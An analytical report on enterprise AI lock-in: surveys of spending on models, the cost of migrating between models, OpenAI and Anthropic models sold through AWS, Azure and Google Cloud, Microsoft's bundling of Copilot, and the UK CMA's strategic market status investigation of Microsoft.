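Google gained ground in the cloud market over roughly the same year in which, if Menlo is right, its share of model spending fell. Gemini therefore can't be the only thing drawing firms to Google Cloud.

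Wang and colleagues at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, got a different ranking when they surveyed 100 senior executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. In their results, published in January 2026, OpenAI received about 56% of these companies' spending on models. The executives expected its share to be 53% in 2026, with Anthropic and Google at 18% each, according to The Decoder.

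Each investor's survey thus put the company it had backed in first place. This does not necessarily mean that either investor distorted its results, since the difference may reflect whom they surveyed. Menlo's 2025 sample included start-ups, while Andreessen Horowitz left out AI coding start-ups and spoke only to large companies, which had often adopted OpenAI early. Wang and colleagues disclosed the OpenAI stake and warned that their respondents were not a random sample.

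The ranking can change again depending on the measure. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 68% of companies used Google Cloud or Gemini for AI in production, compared with 41% for OpenAI. This measure counts each company once, however little it spends, and the Google figure may include companies that run another developer's model on Google Cloud.

In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 81% of companies used three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year before. This also seems to contradict the Azure data, but a company can use several model families without ever replacing a model in an existing application. One with thousands of staff may use one supplier for programming and another for customer service. The figure also includes models that a company was only testing.

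Wang and colleagues found that many companies still ran older OpenAI models because they had adopted them early and the models worked well enough, while 75% of Anthropic's customers had its newest models in production. The report concludes that "switching costs are rising", but a company content with an old model may see no reason to change it.

Surveys also differ on why companies switch models. In Menlo's 2024 survey, as quoted by Willison (2024), companies that moved to a new model most often cited security and safety (46%), with price at 44% and performance at 42%. A year later, Menlo reported that performance drove the decision and that buyers rarely used falling prices to save money on older models.

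### When a switch pays for itself

Suppose a firm spends $100,000 a month on a model and could save 30% by moving to another that does the job equally well. If the migration takes three engineers two months, at $15,000 each per month, it costs $90,000. The firm then saves $30,000 a month and recovers the cost in three months.

The sum is simple, but small changes in the assumptions move it a long way.

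| Case | Monthly saving | Migration cost | Months to recover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | $30,000 | $90,000 | 3 |
| The firm spends only $10,000 a month | $3,000 | $90,000 | 30 |
| Problems double the engineering work | $30,000 | $180,000 | 6 |
| The old supplier cuts its price by 20% | $10,000 | $90,000 | 9 |

The second case probably describes most business applications that a company tried once and left running. Thirty months is too long to wait when better models appear every few months, so the firm keeps the old model. Having ten such applications doesn't shorten the wait unless the firm can share the work of switching between them.

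The third case is common if 45% of swaps end in rework or a return to the old model. A firm that goes back loses the whole $90,000. The fourth case is also realistic. Marshall reports that in November 2026 Anthropic priced Claude Fable 5.2 at 20% below the version it replaced. Customers who wait may get much of the saving by upgrading, though they still have to test the new version.

The table also leaves out cloud spending commitments. If a firm buys the new model outside its cloud and misses its minimum spend as a result, the shortfall payment can cancel out the whole saving.

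### How agents change the sum

Agents use far more tokens than people typing questions. According to Menlo's 2026 report, they now account for 80% of all tokens on OpenRouter, and their traffic there has grown 37-fold since it overtook human traffic in February. If agents raise a firm's monthly bill from $100,000 to $400,000, the same 30% saving would be worth $120,000 a month and would cover the cost of a $90,000 migration in less than a month.

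But the migration would probably cost more than $90,000. An agent that handles a claim from start to finish may call a dozen tools, and one wrong step can spoil all the later ones, so engineers have to test whole sequences of actions. If that raised the cost to $600,000, the firm would need five months to recover it. Agents make switching less attractive only if the cost of moving them grows faster than the bill for running them.

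An agent's memory may be less of an obstacle to switching models than it seems. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) moved an agent's saved state among three models, GLM, Gemma and DeepSeek, and measured how often the agent followed its instructions after being put under pressure. Without a move, the rates were already high, from 93.8% to 97.1%. The gap between models was 3.3 percentage points for GLM and Gemma, 2.5 for Gemma and DeepSeek, and too small to distinguish from chance for GLM and DeepSeek.

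The saved state's influence depended on the new model. After a move to Gemma, the agent behaved more as it had on its old model, while after a move to GLM it behaved more like GLM. A firm could therefore copy its agent's memory perfectly and still find that the agent behaves somewhat differently. The test also covered only compliance, which is one part of what an insurer would need to check.

The software that runs the agents may tie customers down more than the agents' memory does. The essay *Up the Stack* argues that AI companies risk capturing little of the value they create, as earlier builders of infrastructure usually did. Enterprise software companies avoided this partly through high switching costs, and have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades. AI companies therefore have good reason to sell agents and applications instead of plain tokens, and customers who buy them may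 find the model hard to replace.

Suppliers have had uneven success so far in getting companies that use their agent tools to make them their main platform. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August survey on the platforms companies use to build agents. Of 75 companies that used OpenAI's tools, 52 made them their main platform, compared with 17 of the 45 that used Anthropic's. Among all 162 companies that named a main platform, 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic.

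The samples are small and differ from Menlo's, but the contrast with spending on model access is large. Anthropic had 55% of that spending and Google only 9%. Many companies apparently buy Claude and run it inside agents built on someone else's platform, which leaves them fairly free to replace Claude. But a company that has built its agents on Google's platform could change models several times and still find Google hard to leave.

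## What happened when the same models went on sale in rival clouds

Until April 2026, Microsoft was the only one of the three big clouds that sold OpenAI's best models. Six months later, AWS was selling them too, and Google had begun a trial. This change gives a rough test of why customers stay with a cloud. If they choose a cloud for its models, many should have moved to Azure to get GPT, and some should leave now that they can get it elsewhere. If their contracts, data and surrounding services keep them in place, they should stay where they are and wait for their own cloud to offer the models.

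### How Azure lost its exclusive rights

Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider under the same deal. A 2023 agreement continued that exclusivity. The two companies dropped it in January 2025 but kept other parts of the arrangement, including Microsoft's special position in selling software developers access to OpenAI's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026).

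The first loosening changed where OpenAI could rent computers but left unchanged where customers could buy GPT. By June 2025 OpenAI was renting from Google Cloud, as IT Brew (2025) reported, and later that year it promised to spend $38 billion with AWS. At that point, neither Google nor AWS could offer OpenAI's leading models to its own customers.

That ended on 27 April 2026, when Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could serve all its products on any cloud. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's products still "ship first on Azure", unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share until 2030, at the same percentage as before and up to a fixed total. Microsoft did not disclose the percentage or the total.

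OpenAI's models reached AWS the next day. Foley (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with AWS and Google Cloud, so the plans were probably well advanced before the permission came.

| Date in 2026 | Cloud | What customers could get |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April | AWS | GPT-5.5 and Codex, in a limited preview |
| June | AWS | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Codex, on general sale |
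| 9 July | AWS | The three GPT-5.6 models, on general sale |
| 8 September | AWS | GPT-6 Astra, on general sale |
| 21 October | Google Cloud | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, for selected customers |

The AWS dates come from Amazon and OpenAI (2026). The Google entry is easy to overstate. It was a private preview, with no published prices, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026). Approved customers could use it for development and internal tests but not in working products, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud’s Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026) adds. OpenAI said general availability would follow within weeks. (Google Cloud did already host OpenAI's smaller open-weight models, which anyone may run.)

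In June, Oracle and OpenAI announced that customers of Oracle's smaller cloud would also be able to pay for GPT and Codex with their existing Oracle credits, according to DataCenterNews' *OpenAI & Oracle to offer models on OCI Marketplace* (2026).

### Claude is on all three clouds, Gemini on one

Anthropic was the first developer to sell its models through AWS and Google in this way, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. Microsoft began selling Claude later, so customers can buy it from all three cloud providers or directly from Anthropic.

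Gemini has spread much less. AWS and Azure did not sell it in May. In October, Google claimed that no other hyperscale cloud offered Gemini, Claude and GPT together, which suggests that little had changed. But Google is no longer the only seller. Oracle's *Generative AI Service Partner* describes Oracle as the first hyperscaler outside Google to offer Gemini as a managed service.

OpenAI and Anthropic have no large cloud business to protect, so each additional seller mostly brings them customers. If Google sold Gemini through AWS and Azure, it would give those rivals a product that their customers can now get only by opening an account elsewhere. Google was willing to offer Gemini through Oracle, which is a much smaller threat.

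### What each side gains

AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said in April that customers had long wanted to run OpenAI's models where their applications and data already were (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud*). Garman has an obvious interest in saying so, but OpenAI's behaviour fits the claim. For years GPT was a reason to move to Azure, yet enough large companies evidently stayed on AWS for OpenAI to want to sell to them there.

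The developer gets access to customers who have already approved the cloud as a supplier and may have committed to spending money with it. Anthropic told investors that selling through Amazon, Google and Microsoft gave it a reach that no single organisation could easily copy. The developer also gets computing power without signing a long contract for it, though Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think it pays more for that flexibility.

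Mike Leone, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told Fried that Google doesn't necessarily lose out when a customer picks GPT over Gemini, because the customer still pays Google for the cloud platform, data services and security. The cloud provider also takes a cut of the model's price.

Reuters obtained a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus in September 2026, and 龙 reports its findings in a Chinese-language article, *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. In 2025 Anthropic made about $2.16 billion of sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid the two companies about $351 million in distribution fees on those sales, or 16 cents per dollar.

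Where the cloud charges the same price as the developer, the developer bears the cloud's fee. Anthropic would have had little reason to give up a sixth of the price if its own sales staff could have won the same customers as cheaply. The 16 cents is therefore a rough measure of what the clouds' hold on customers is worth to an outsider. It overstates the value of lock-in alone, because the fee also pays for work such as selling, sending invoices and collecting payment.

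The clouds earn more than this, since they also charge for infrastructure. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues believe that AWS also gets extra payments if sales pass certain levels. They estimated in May 2026 that Bedrock had an operating margin of about 55%, well above what AWS would make by renting out the chips. But AWS also takes more risk this way, because nobody has promised to use a given amount of Claude. These are estimates from outside the company, but they explain why a cloud with its own models would be happy to sell a rival's.

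### Buying direct or through the cloud

The insurer with the claims application could buy Claude in three ways without leaving AWS. It could open an account with Anthropic, use Bedrock, where AWS runs the model, or use Claude Platform on AWS. With this last service, available from May 2026, Anthropic runs the model and AWS handles sign-in and billing. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes most of the differences.

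| | Direct from Anthropic | Claude Platform on AWS | Claude on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the service | Anthropic | Anthropic | AWS |
| Who processes the data | Anthropic | Anthropic | AWS |
| New features | On release | Usually the same day | When AWS adds them |
| Who sends the bill | Anthropic | AWS | AWS |
| Counts towards an AWS commitment | No | Yes | Yes, if the contract accepts it |

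Claude Platform on AWS costs the same as a direct account with Anthropic, according to AWS. A customer that chooses it gives up only a few features and accepts some lower limits. For example, an agent that works unattended must have its access renewed after six hours, which Anthropic's own service doesn't require.

At launch, Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* told customers that their data would be processed outside AWS. According to the newer documentation, the data is processed on AWS machines, except for workspaces that customers created before 18 September 2026. In both versions, Anthropic handles the data, which may matter more to an insurer's lawyers than the location of the machines.

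Google has copied the arrangement. Since 22 October, its customers have been able to choose between Google-managed and Anthropic-managed versions of Claude, and Google bills for both. With the Google-managed version, keeping requests within one region or group of regions costs 10% more than letting them go anywhere, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*.

AWS matches OpenAI's list prices, and customers who use GPT there don't have to share their data with OpenAI. Microsoft has the right to get OpenAI's products first, but with no stated minimum lead, so its head start could be months or hours. Google's customers waited longer than Amazon's for GPT-6 Astra, which entered Google's private preview six weeks after it went on general sale at AWS.

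Changing how a company buys Claude is much less work than changing clouds. A company that moves from a direct account to Claude Platform on AWS must create a new account, with new keys and settings, but its applications send requests in the same format. It can run both accounts side by side and move gradually. However, a special price negotiated for Bedrock doesn't automatically carry over.

### Where customers buy

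The draft prospectus gives the share of Anthropic's revenue that came through Amazon's and Google's clouds in each of three years. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, Rijo (2026) gives the yearly totals from the public version of October 2026. Multiplying the shares by these totals shows how fast revenue through each cloud grew.

| Year | Total revenue | Share through Amazon and Google | Amount through them | Everything else |
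|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | $5 million | $36 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | $124 million | $262 million |
| 2025 | $4,585 million | 47% | $2,160 million | $2,425 million |

Sales through the two clouds grew about 17-fold in 2025, while all other sales grew about ninefold. A growing share of spending therefore went through the clouds, though customers also kept buying directly.

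The clouds' 47% share depends on Anthropic's choice to book the full price as revenue and treat the cloud's cut as a selling expense. OpenAI has told investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replies that accounting rules require this treatment because it sets the price and delivers the service. Subtracting the $351 million from both the cloud sales and the total reduces the clouds' share only to 43%.

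Among businesses, the share is probably higher than 47%, because "everything else" includes Claude app subscriptions bought by individuals, who have no AWS commitments to use up. It also seems to include sales through Microsoft. The figures are already old, though, and the split may have changed. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, three and a half times its revenue for all of 2025.

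No comparable figures exist for OpenAI. Fried noted in October that neither Amazon nor OpenAI had said how much extra business the Bedrock arrangement had brought.

### Did Azure lose business?

Investors expected the end of Microsoft's exclusive rights to do the company some damage. Its shares fell about 3% on the news, while Amazon's and Alphabet's rose slightly, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*. But one day's share price reflects investors' guesses about the future, and the same announcement also changed several payments between the companies.

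Market shares changed in almost the opposite way to what one would expect if GPT were drawing customers from one cloud to another. Synergy Research Group estimates that Microsoft's share of the cloud market fell from 21% in the last quarter of 2025 to 19% in the third quarter of 2026. AWS also lost two points, even though it had gained OpenAI's models, and Google gained two points before it had any of OpenAI's leading models to sell.

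Azure did not shrink either. The same estimates imply that Microsoft's quarterly cloud revenue rose from about $25 billion to $32 billion. Some customers may have moved their GPT spending from Azure to Bedrock during those months, but growth elsewhere in Microsoft's cloud business would hide it. OpenAI's models had also been on general sale at AWS for only about four months by the end of September, and a customer with two years left on an Azure commitment had a good reason to wait.

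The years before April 2026 are more informative, because AWS then had to compete without GPT. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Bedrock grew from 9% of AWS's AI revenue in early 2025 to 37% a year later, and that 80–90% or more of Bedrock customers used Anthropic's Claude models. Many of these customers may have preferred Claude anyway, particularly for programming. But a cloud could evidently compete without the best-known model as long as it had one that was about as good.

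That partly supports Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues' view that access to leading models is what sets platforms apart. A cloud with no such model might have lost many customers, but none of the three has been in that position recently enough to test this. Once all three can sell at least two of the leading model families, the advantage shrinks, and Leone expects it to pass to "whoever does the best job with a company's data, governance, and costs."

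### Other reasons to buy through a cloud

Spending commitments seem to explain some of the growth in cloud sales. They can't explain all of it, because AWS and Google customers already had commitments in 2023, when only 11% of Anthropic's revenue came through those clouds. Perhaps commitments began to matter only when AI bills became large, since a firm spending $2,000 on a trial will hardly care which budget it comes from.

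Security rules could produce the same growth. Anthropic tells organisations to use Bedrock if they need certain US government security approvals, must meet US rules on health records, or want AWS to be the only company that processes their data. A hospital would follow that advice even if it had no commitment to AWS. As AI spreads from start-ups to hospitals, banks and government agencies, the clouds' share of sales should rise even if no contract rewards customers for buying through them.

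Scarce computing power is another possible explanation. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues argue that the key to Amazon's lead in selling tokens was "simply having more compute capacity" than its rivals. They thought Google was short of capacity and Microsoft used much of its own for internal projects and OpenAI. If they are right, some customers bought Claude from AWS because AWS could supply it. Claude Platform on AWS uses a separate pool of machines from Bedrock and from Anthropic's direct service, so a customer that keeps reaching its usage limits has a reason to use more than one of these services.

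Customers' statements support several explanations. One customer quoted in Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* said that using its existing access controls and counting the usage towards its Google commitment "made it an easy decision". It also stressed getting new features on the first day. Three customers whom Anthropic quoted for the AWS version, including the routing service OpenRouter, mentioned access controls, features and support, but not commitments. Anthropic picked all of these quotes for advertising, so they show which reasons customers have but not how common each one is.

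Claude Platform on AWS could help to separate these causes because the model, the operator, the price and nearly all the features are the same as when buying direct. A customer that prefers it must want the AWS sign-in and records, the single bill, the separate capacity or the drawdown. If customers without a commitment chose it about as often as customers with one, the commitment could not be having much effect on the choice. If customers behind on their minimum chose it far more often, that would be strong evidence of the effect described in the example of the firm that was $1 million short. AWS and Anthropic have the records to make this comparison, but neither has published one.

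### Developers make commitments too

The cloud companies that sell the models also invest in the models' developers. In a January 2025 report, US Federal Trade Commission staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the developers had to spend much of the invested money on the investor's cloud. They warned that this requirement could raise the developers' switching costs, and that the investors could gain access to sensitive information about the developers.

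Since then, most of the exclusive rights have ended, and the financial commitments have become much larger. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper by April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. Amazon then invested another $5 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more. Anthropic has promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over the next decade. That is at least four times the new investment, so most of the money will have to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

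OpenAI has a similar relationship with Amazon. Observatorio Global UDLAP, citing CNBC, reports that a few months after OpenAI committed $38 billion to AWS, Amazon pledged to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to use two gigawatts of Amazon's chips. OpenAI's models went on sale on AWS soon afterwards. Microsoft remains a major shareholder in OpenAI, so it gains when OpenAI does well on a rival's cloud.

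Anthropic's total is even larger. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's draft prospectus showed $518 billion in computing commitments that it largely cannot cancel. The title quotes one of these obligations, whose wording resembles the shortfall clauses that ordinary cloud customers sign. The public filing in October showed at least $269 billion in commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. At its revenue rate in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic would need nearly six years of revenue to cover that amount.

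Anthropic owes money to all three clouds and sells through all three, so these promises don't force it to favour one, any more than Snap's did. But they do make it dependent on its competitors. Anthropic warned investors that the clouds can see its prices and commercial terms, which could influence how much computing they give it and how hard they promote Claude. At the end of 2025, Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of the money that Anthropic's customers owed it.

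The promises also limit how much business the hyperscalers lose when customers buy direct. If the insurer closed its Bedrock account and bought Claude from Anthropic, AWS would lose its distribution fee and the insurer would lose its drawdown. But much of the money would still go to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, because Anthropic has to pay them for computing.

Anthropic has warned that most of its own large customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time. Two customers each accounted for 12% of its revenue in 2025. If an AWS customer replaced Claude with GPT on Bedrock, Anthropic would lose the sale and still owe Amazon for the machines, while AWS would keep the customer and take its share of OpenAI's sale instead.

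## What happened when AI assistants were bundled with office software

OpenAI and Anthropic sell through the big clouds partly to reach customers who won't switch providers. Office software has such customers too. Microsoft 365, which includes Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, had more than 450 million paid commercial seats (single-user licences) in January 2026, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats* (2026). If a software bundle ties customers down as firmly as the lock-in argument implies, it should have been easy for Microsoft to sell those users an AI assistant.

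### Three ways to sell an assistant

Microsoft began selling its assistant, Copilot, to large businesses in November 2023 as an addition to its office suite, at $30 per user per month. This version can use a person's own emails, meetings and files to answer questions, while a simpler version, Copilot Chat, uses information from the web. Microsoft includes Copilot Chat at no extra cost with the vast majority of its business licences, according to Anonymous provider of AI services (2026), a submission to the CMA from a company that competes with Copilot.

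In May 2026 Microsoft also put paid Copilot in a more expensive suite, Microsoft 365 E7, along with E5 (previously the top version), some identity tools and Agent 365, a product for managing AI agents.

Until January 2025, Google sold its Gemini assistant as an add-on to Google Workspace. A firm that paid $12 per user for the Business Standard version could add Gemini for another $20. Google then included Gemini in the suite and raised the price to $14.

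AWS had no comparable office suite to build on, so it launched a separate assistant for office workers, Quick Suite, in October 2025 at $20 or $40 per user. Quick Suite has to connect to a mail system, usually a competitor's, to answer a question about someone's email.

### What a customer saves by refusing

The table uses US list prices per user per month, from the dates shown. Large customers negotiate their own.

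| Offer | With the assistant | Without it | Saved by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 E5, Copilot added separately (mid-2026) | $90 | $60 | $30 |
| Microsoft 365 E7 (mid-2026) | $99 | $75, for E5 and Agent 365 | $24 |
| Google Workspace Business Standard (January 2025) | $14 | Not on sale | $0 |
| AWS Quick Suite, cheaper version (October 2025) | $20 | $0 | $20 |

A firm on E5 that declines Copilot saves the full $30, which it can spend on a rival. A firm on E7 saves at most $24 and also loses the identity tools, so a rival that charges $30 would have to cut its price by at least 20% to match that saving. This puts the rival at a disadvantage, but a much smaller one than the 70% cut in the hypothetical office bundle.

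Google's customers save nothing by switching Gemini off. After the bundling, a firm with 1,000 staff that had already bought Gemini for everyone paid $216,000 a year less, while one that had never wanted it paid $24,000 more. Another company's assistant therefore has to be worth its full price on top of what the firm already pays for Gemini. On price alone, this makes Google's bundle harder for a rival to beat than Microsoft's, even though Google's price increase was small. But far fewer firms use Google's suite. The anonymous provider cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that Microsoft 365 has 77% of the market for online office software.

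Customers who don't want Copilot Chat get no discount, as with Google's bundle. Microsoft also raised its suite prices in mid-2026, and Office 365 for IT Pros expected the increase to bring in roughly $10 billion. That is about $22 a year for each of 450 million seats, or a little under $2 a month.

### Mail, files and the button in the toolbar

Price may matter less than which information an assistant can access. Suppose the insurer's staff use Outlook and Teams, and a manager asks an assistant what the team decided about a disputed flood claim. The answer is spread over an email thread, a recorded meeting and a spreadsheet. The assistant has to find all three, check that the manager is allowed to read them, and combine them. Microsoft runs every system involved, and Copilot gets this knowledge of the organisation through a layer Microsoft calls Work IQ.

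Other companies' assistants can reach much of the same data through Microsoft Graph, the standard connection to Microsoft 365. According to the anonymous provider, Graph gives them less than Copilot gets, particularly for Teams meetings, protected documents and whatever the user has open. Many of the connections that give fuller access, including one to Work IQ, require a Copilot licence. A firm that prefers a rival's agent may therefore have to buy Copilot as well, at a list price of $30. If this is right, the requirement is a bigger obstacle to rivals than any discount in the table. The provider concedes that outsiders may have partial access to some of these capabilities.

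Microsoft (2026), in its reply to the CMA, says that other suppliers can connect their products through "the same extensibility points and APIs that Microsoft itself uses". (An API is an interface through which one program calls another.) Microsoft also supports the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic for linking AI agents to data and tools. However, it described its data layers to investors as "an unmatched context engine". Both statements could be true if rivals can use the layers but have to pay Microsoft for them. Giving Copilot and a rival the same questions about the same mailbox would test this, but neither submission offers such a comparison.

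Copilot also has an advantage because it appears inside Word and Teams meetings without a separate installation. An office worker who wants to summarise a document will often use the button that is already there. Rivals can build add-ons, but the anonymous provider says they cannot get equal visibility or become the default.

Employers decide, through their administrators, which assistants staff can use. Microsoft points out that Copilot is optional and that an administrator must choose to deploy it. This control also slows rivals down, because an administrator has to approve each new product and decide what it may read.

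The evidence on single sign-on, which lets staff use one account for many applications, favours Microsoft. Microsoft has its own product, Entra ID, but many firms use Okta, an independent supplier, and Microsoft 365 is one of the main applications they open with it. Microsoft also cites Okta's figure that 48% of Okta customers use both Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. That figure overstates how common the combination is among firms generally, because firms with software from several suppliers have the most reason to buy Okta.

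### The model changes and the customer stays

Copilot originally used only OpenAI's models. In September 2025 Microsoft added Anthropic's Claude, starting with Researcher (Copilot's tool for longer investigations) and the software that firms use to build their own agents. A firm could then move a task from GPT to Claude without signing a contract with Anthropic or reconnecting its mail and files.

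This separates model and supplier further than Bedrock does, because Microsoft does much of the choosing and testing itself. Many users may not know or care which model wrote their summary.

Customers get better models without having to migrate, but they also lose a reason to leave Microsoft. If Claude overtakes GPT at drafting letters, a Copilot customer can wait for Microsoft to offer Claude. Anthropic then gains a sale through Microsoft but may lose a larger sale of its own assistant, Claude Enterprise. Microsoft markets Copilot as having better access to work data than Claude Enterprise.

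### Has the bundle sold the assistant?

Microsoft first published the number of paid Copilot seats in January 2026. According to *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026), the figure excludes consumer plans and people who use only the free Copilot Chat.

| Reported | Paid Copilot seats | Share of 450 million |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 15 million | 3.3% |
| Spring 2026 | Over 20 million | 4.4% |
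| July 2026 | Over 30 million | 6.7% |

The spring figure comes from *microsoft q3 fy26 earnings*, a blog post by a company that sells Microsoft services. The July figure comes from *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes 30 Million Paid Seats* (Law, 2026). The shares for the later dates are slightly too high because the number of Microsoft 365 seats was growing by about 6% a year.

More than two and a half years after the launch, about 14 of every 15 seats had no paid Copilot, even though Microsoft already handled its customers' mail and files, gave Copilot a default button and offered a free version to draw people in. This counts heavily against the strongest version of the lock-in argument, that a company controlling the office suite can decide which assistant its customers buy.

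But Copilot's low share doesn't show that customers chose a rival. Many may have decided that no assistant was worth $30 a month, a 50% increase on the price of E5. The share also doesn't show whether customers left the suite, because a firm can reject Copilot, buy ChatGPT for its staff and keep paying for Outlook and Excel.

Growth also sped up sharply. Microsoft added about 5 million paid seats between the January and spring reports, and about 10 million between spring and July. At 10 million a quarter, Copilot would take more than ten years to reach the rest of the 450 million. If the quarterly additions kept doubling, it would take five quarters. Neither is a forecast, but the difference between them shows how little can be concluded from the 6.7% figure.

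E7 went on sale during the quarter with the biggest increase in Copilot seats. The more expensive bundle may have attracted buyers that Copilot alone had not, or Copilot may have improved. We can't determine which from the seat total, because it combines licences bought separately with any included in E7. A firm that moved to E7 mainly for its security and agent tools would presumably add to the Copilot count even if its staff never opened Copilot.

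There are few figures on how much people use these assistants. *microsoft q3 fy26 earnings* describes Copilot as "now as big as Outlook". Copilot has 20 million paid seats and Outlook has hundreds of millions of users, so this can't refer to the number of people. It may mean that people who have Copilot open it about as often as they open their mail. That would be impressive, but firms tend to give the first licences to their keenest staff. For Google, seat numbers don't show how much Gemini is used, because every Workspace customer on the new plans has it whether or not anyone uses it.

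The evidence that staff prefer rival assistants is mostly anecdotal. The best-known case, reported by Bloomberg in June 2025, is Amgen, an American drug company. Amgen had announced that it would buy Copilot for 20,000 employees, but about a year later it was expanding its use of ChatGPT, after staff found it helpful for research and for summarising scientific documents. Copilot remained useful for work inside Outlook and Teams. One company's experience is weak evidence about others, but Amgen's staff turned to ChatGPT for tasks that didn't need access to work data, which is what one would expect if that access is Copilot's main advantage.

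### The UK investigation

The CMA opened an investigation of Microsoft's business software on 14 May 2026, under a law that lets it give a company "strategic market status" (SMS). The CMA can then write rules for that company without showing that any harm has already happened. The status imposes no rules by itself and doesn't imply wrongdoing.

The CMA's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026) sets out the tests for that status. Microsoft must have substantial and entrenched market power, judged over at least the next five years, and a position of strategic significance, for example because many other businesses depend on its products. The investigation covers office software, Windows on PCs and servers, databases and security software. It includes both Copilot's features inside the office applications and the separate Copilot app. According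 to the CMA, 20–30 million people in UK organisations used Microsoft's office software in the 2025 financial year.

Besides software licensing on rival clouds, the CMA listed three possible problems: technical limits on combining Microsoft's products with others, bundling, and defaults that steer users. On bundling, it wants customers to be able to pick an alternative "without any commercial penalty", including when a supplier adds new tools to an existing package. By that standard, E7 would impose a small penalty, because it reduces what a customer saves by refusing Copilot by $6. Whether Copilot Chat's being free counts as a penalty is debatable. The CMA also accepts that bundles can be convenient and cheaper, and that close integration can improve security.

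Responses were due by 4 June. The anonymous provider said firms stay with Microsoft because staff have spent their careers on its software, company agreements typically run for at least three years, and a consultant whose client uses PowerPoint needs it too. It also said the UK public sector spent £1.9 billion on Microsoft licences in 2024–25. These points about the suite are more solid than the provider's claims about AI, most of which rest on how Microsoft's products appear to a competitor.

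The Coalition for Fair Software Licensing (2026) called Microsoft's power in business software "unparalleled", and Adshead (2026) reported in *The £1,100 lock-in* that even a parish council sent evidence. But ITIF, an American think tank, argued in *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026) that Copilot faces many rivals and that Google Workspace is gaining share.

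In its reply, Microsoft disputed nearly everything, saying that the five product groups are separate businesses, each with strong competitors, and that customers can buy suites at several prices or mix products from different suppliers. It pointed to the success of specialists such as Okta, Slack and the security company CrowdStrike. On AI, it noted that ChatGPT had reached 900 million weekly users and Gemini more than 900 million monthly users, and called this "fundamentally inconsistent" with entrenched power.

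Those numbers are good evidence of competition between assistants, although they include many people using them at home. They tell us little about competition with the office suite, since nobody has to give up Excel to use ChatGPT. Microsoft's better argument is that AI lets small teams build business software quickly, so a judgement about the next five years can't assume that the old barriers will last. The anonymous provider expects the opposite, because an agent is only as useful as the work data it can reach, and much of that data is in Microsoft 365. The two disagree about whether agents will replace office software or depend on it, and the seat figures so far suggest that neither has happened on a large scale.

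On 16 October the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft in all five areas. It found that the company had a "strong position" in each and attributed this to "the barriers customers face when switching" (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*). Those barriers include commercial practices and integration advantages that encourage customers to take more of Microsoft's products (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*). By the CMA's count, more than one million British businesses and public bodies use the software (Salvador, 2026, *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*).

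The CMA was more tentative about AI. It said it would examine whether customers can freely choose the best AI tools and whether other suppliers have a "level playing field" against Copilot. It also linked the freedom to switch to national resilience. The proposal is strong official support for the view that Microsoft's software is hard to leave, but it contains no finding that bundling Copilot has harmed rival assistants.

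Microsoft said it disagreed, and that all its products, "including Copilot, are open and interoperable". The consultation closed on 13 November, and the CMA published the responses on 2 December. Microsoft argued that the proposal was too broad and that commercial success is not evidence of entrenched power, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026). Microsoft is right about the second point. To tell satisfied customers from trapped ones, the CMA has again commissioned Jigsaw Research, this time to interview Microsoft's UK customers about their alternatives and how easily they could switch.

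Google, which sells a rival office suite and a rival cloud, supported the designation. So did the Open Cloud Coalition, a group of cloud companies that includes Google. The coalition cited an estimate by the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, that Microsoft's licensing practices cost the public sector about £60 million a year. That is about 3% of the £1.9 billion that the public sector spends on Microsoft licences.

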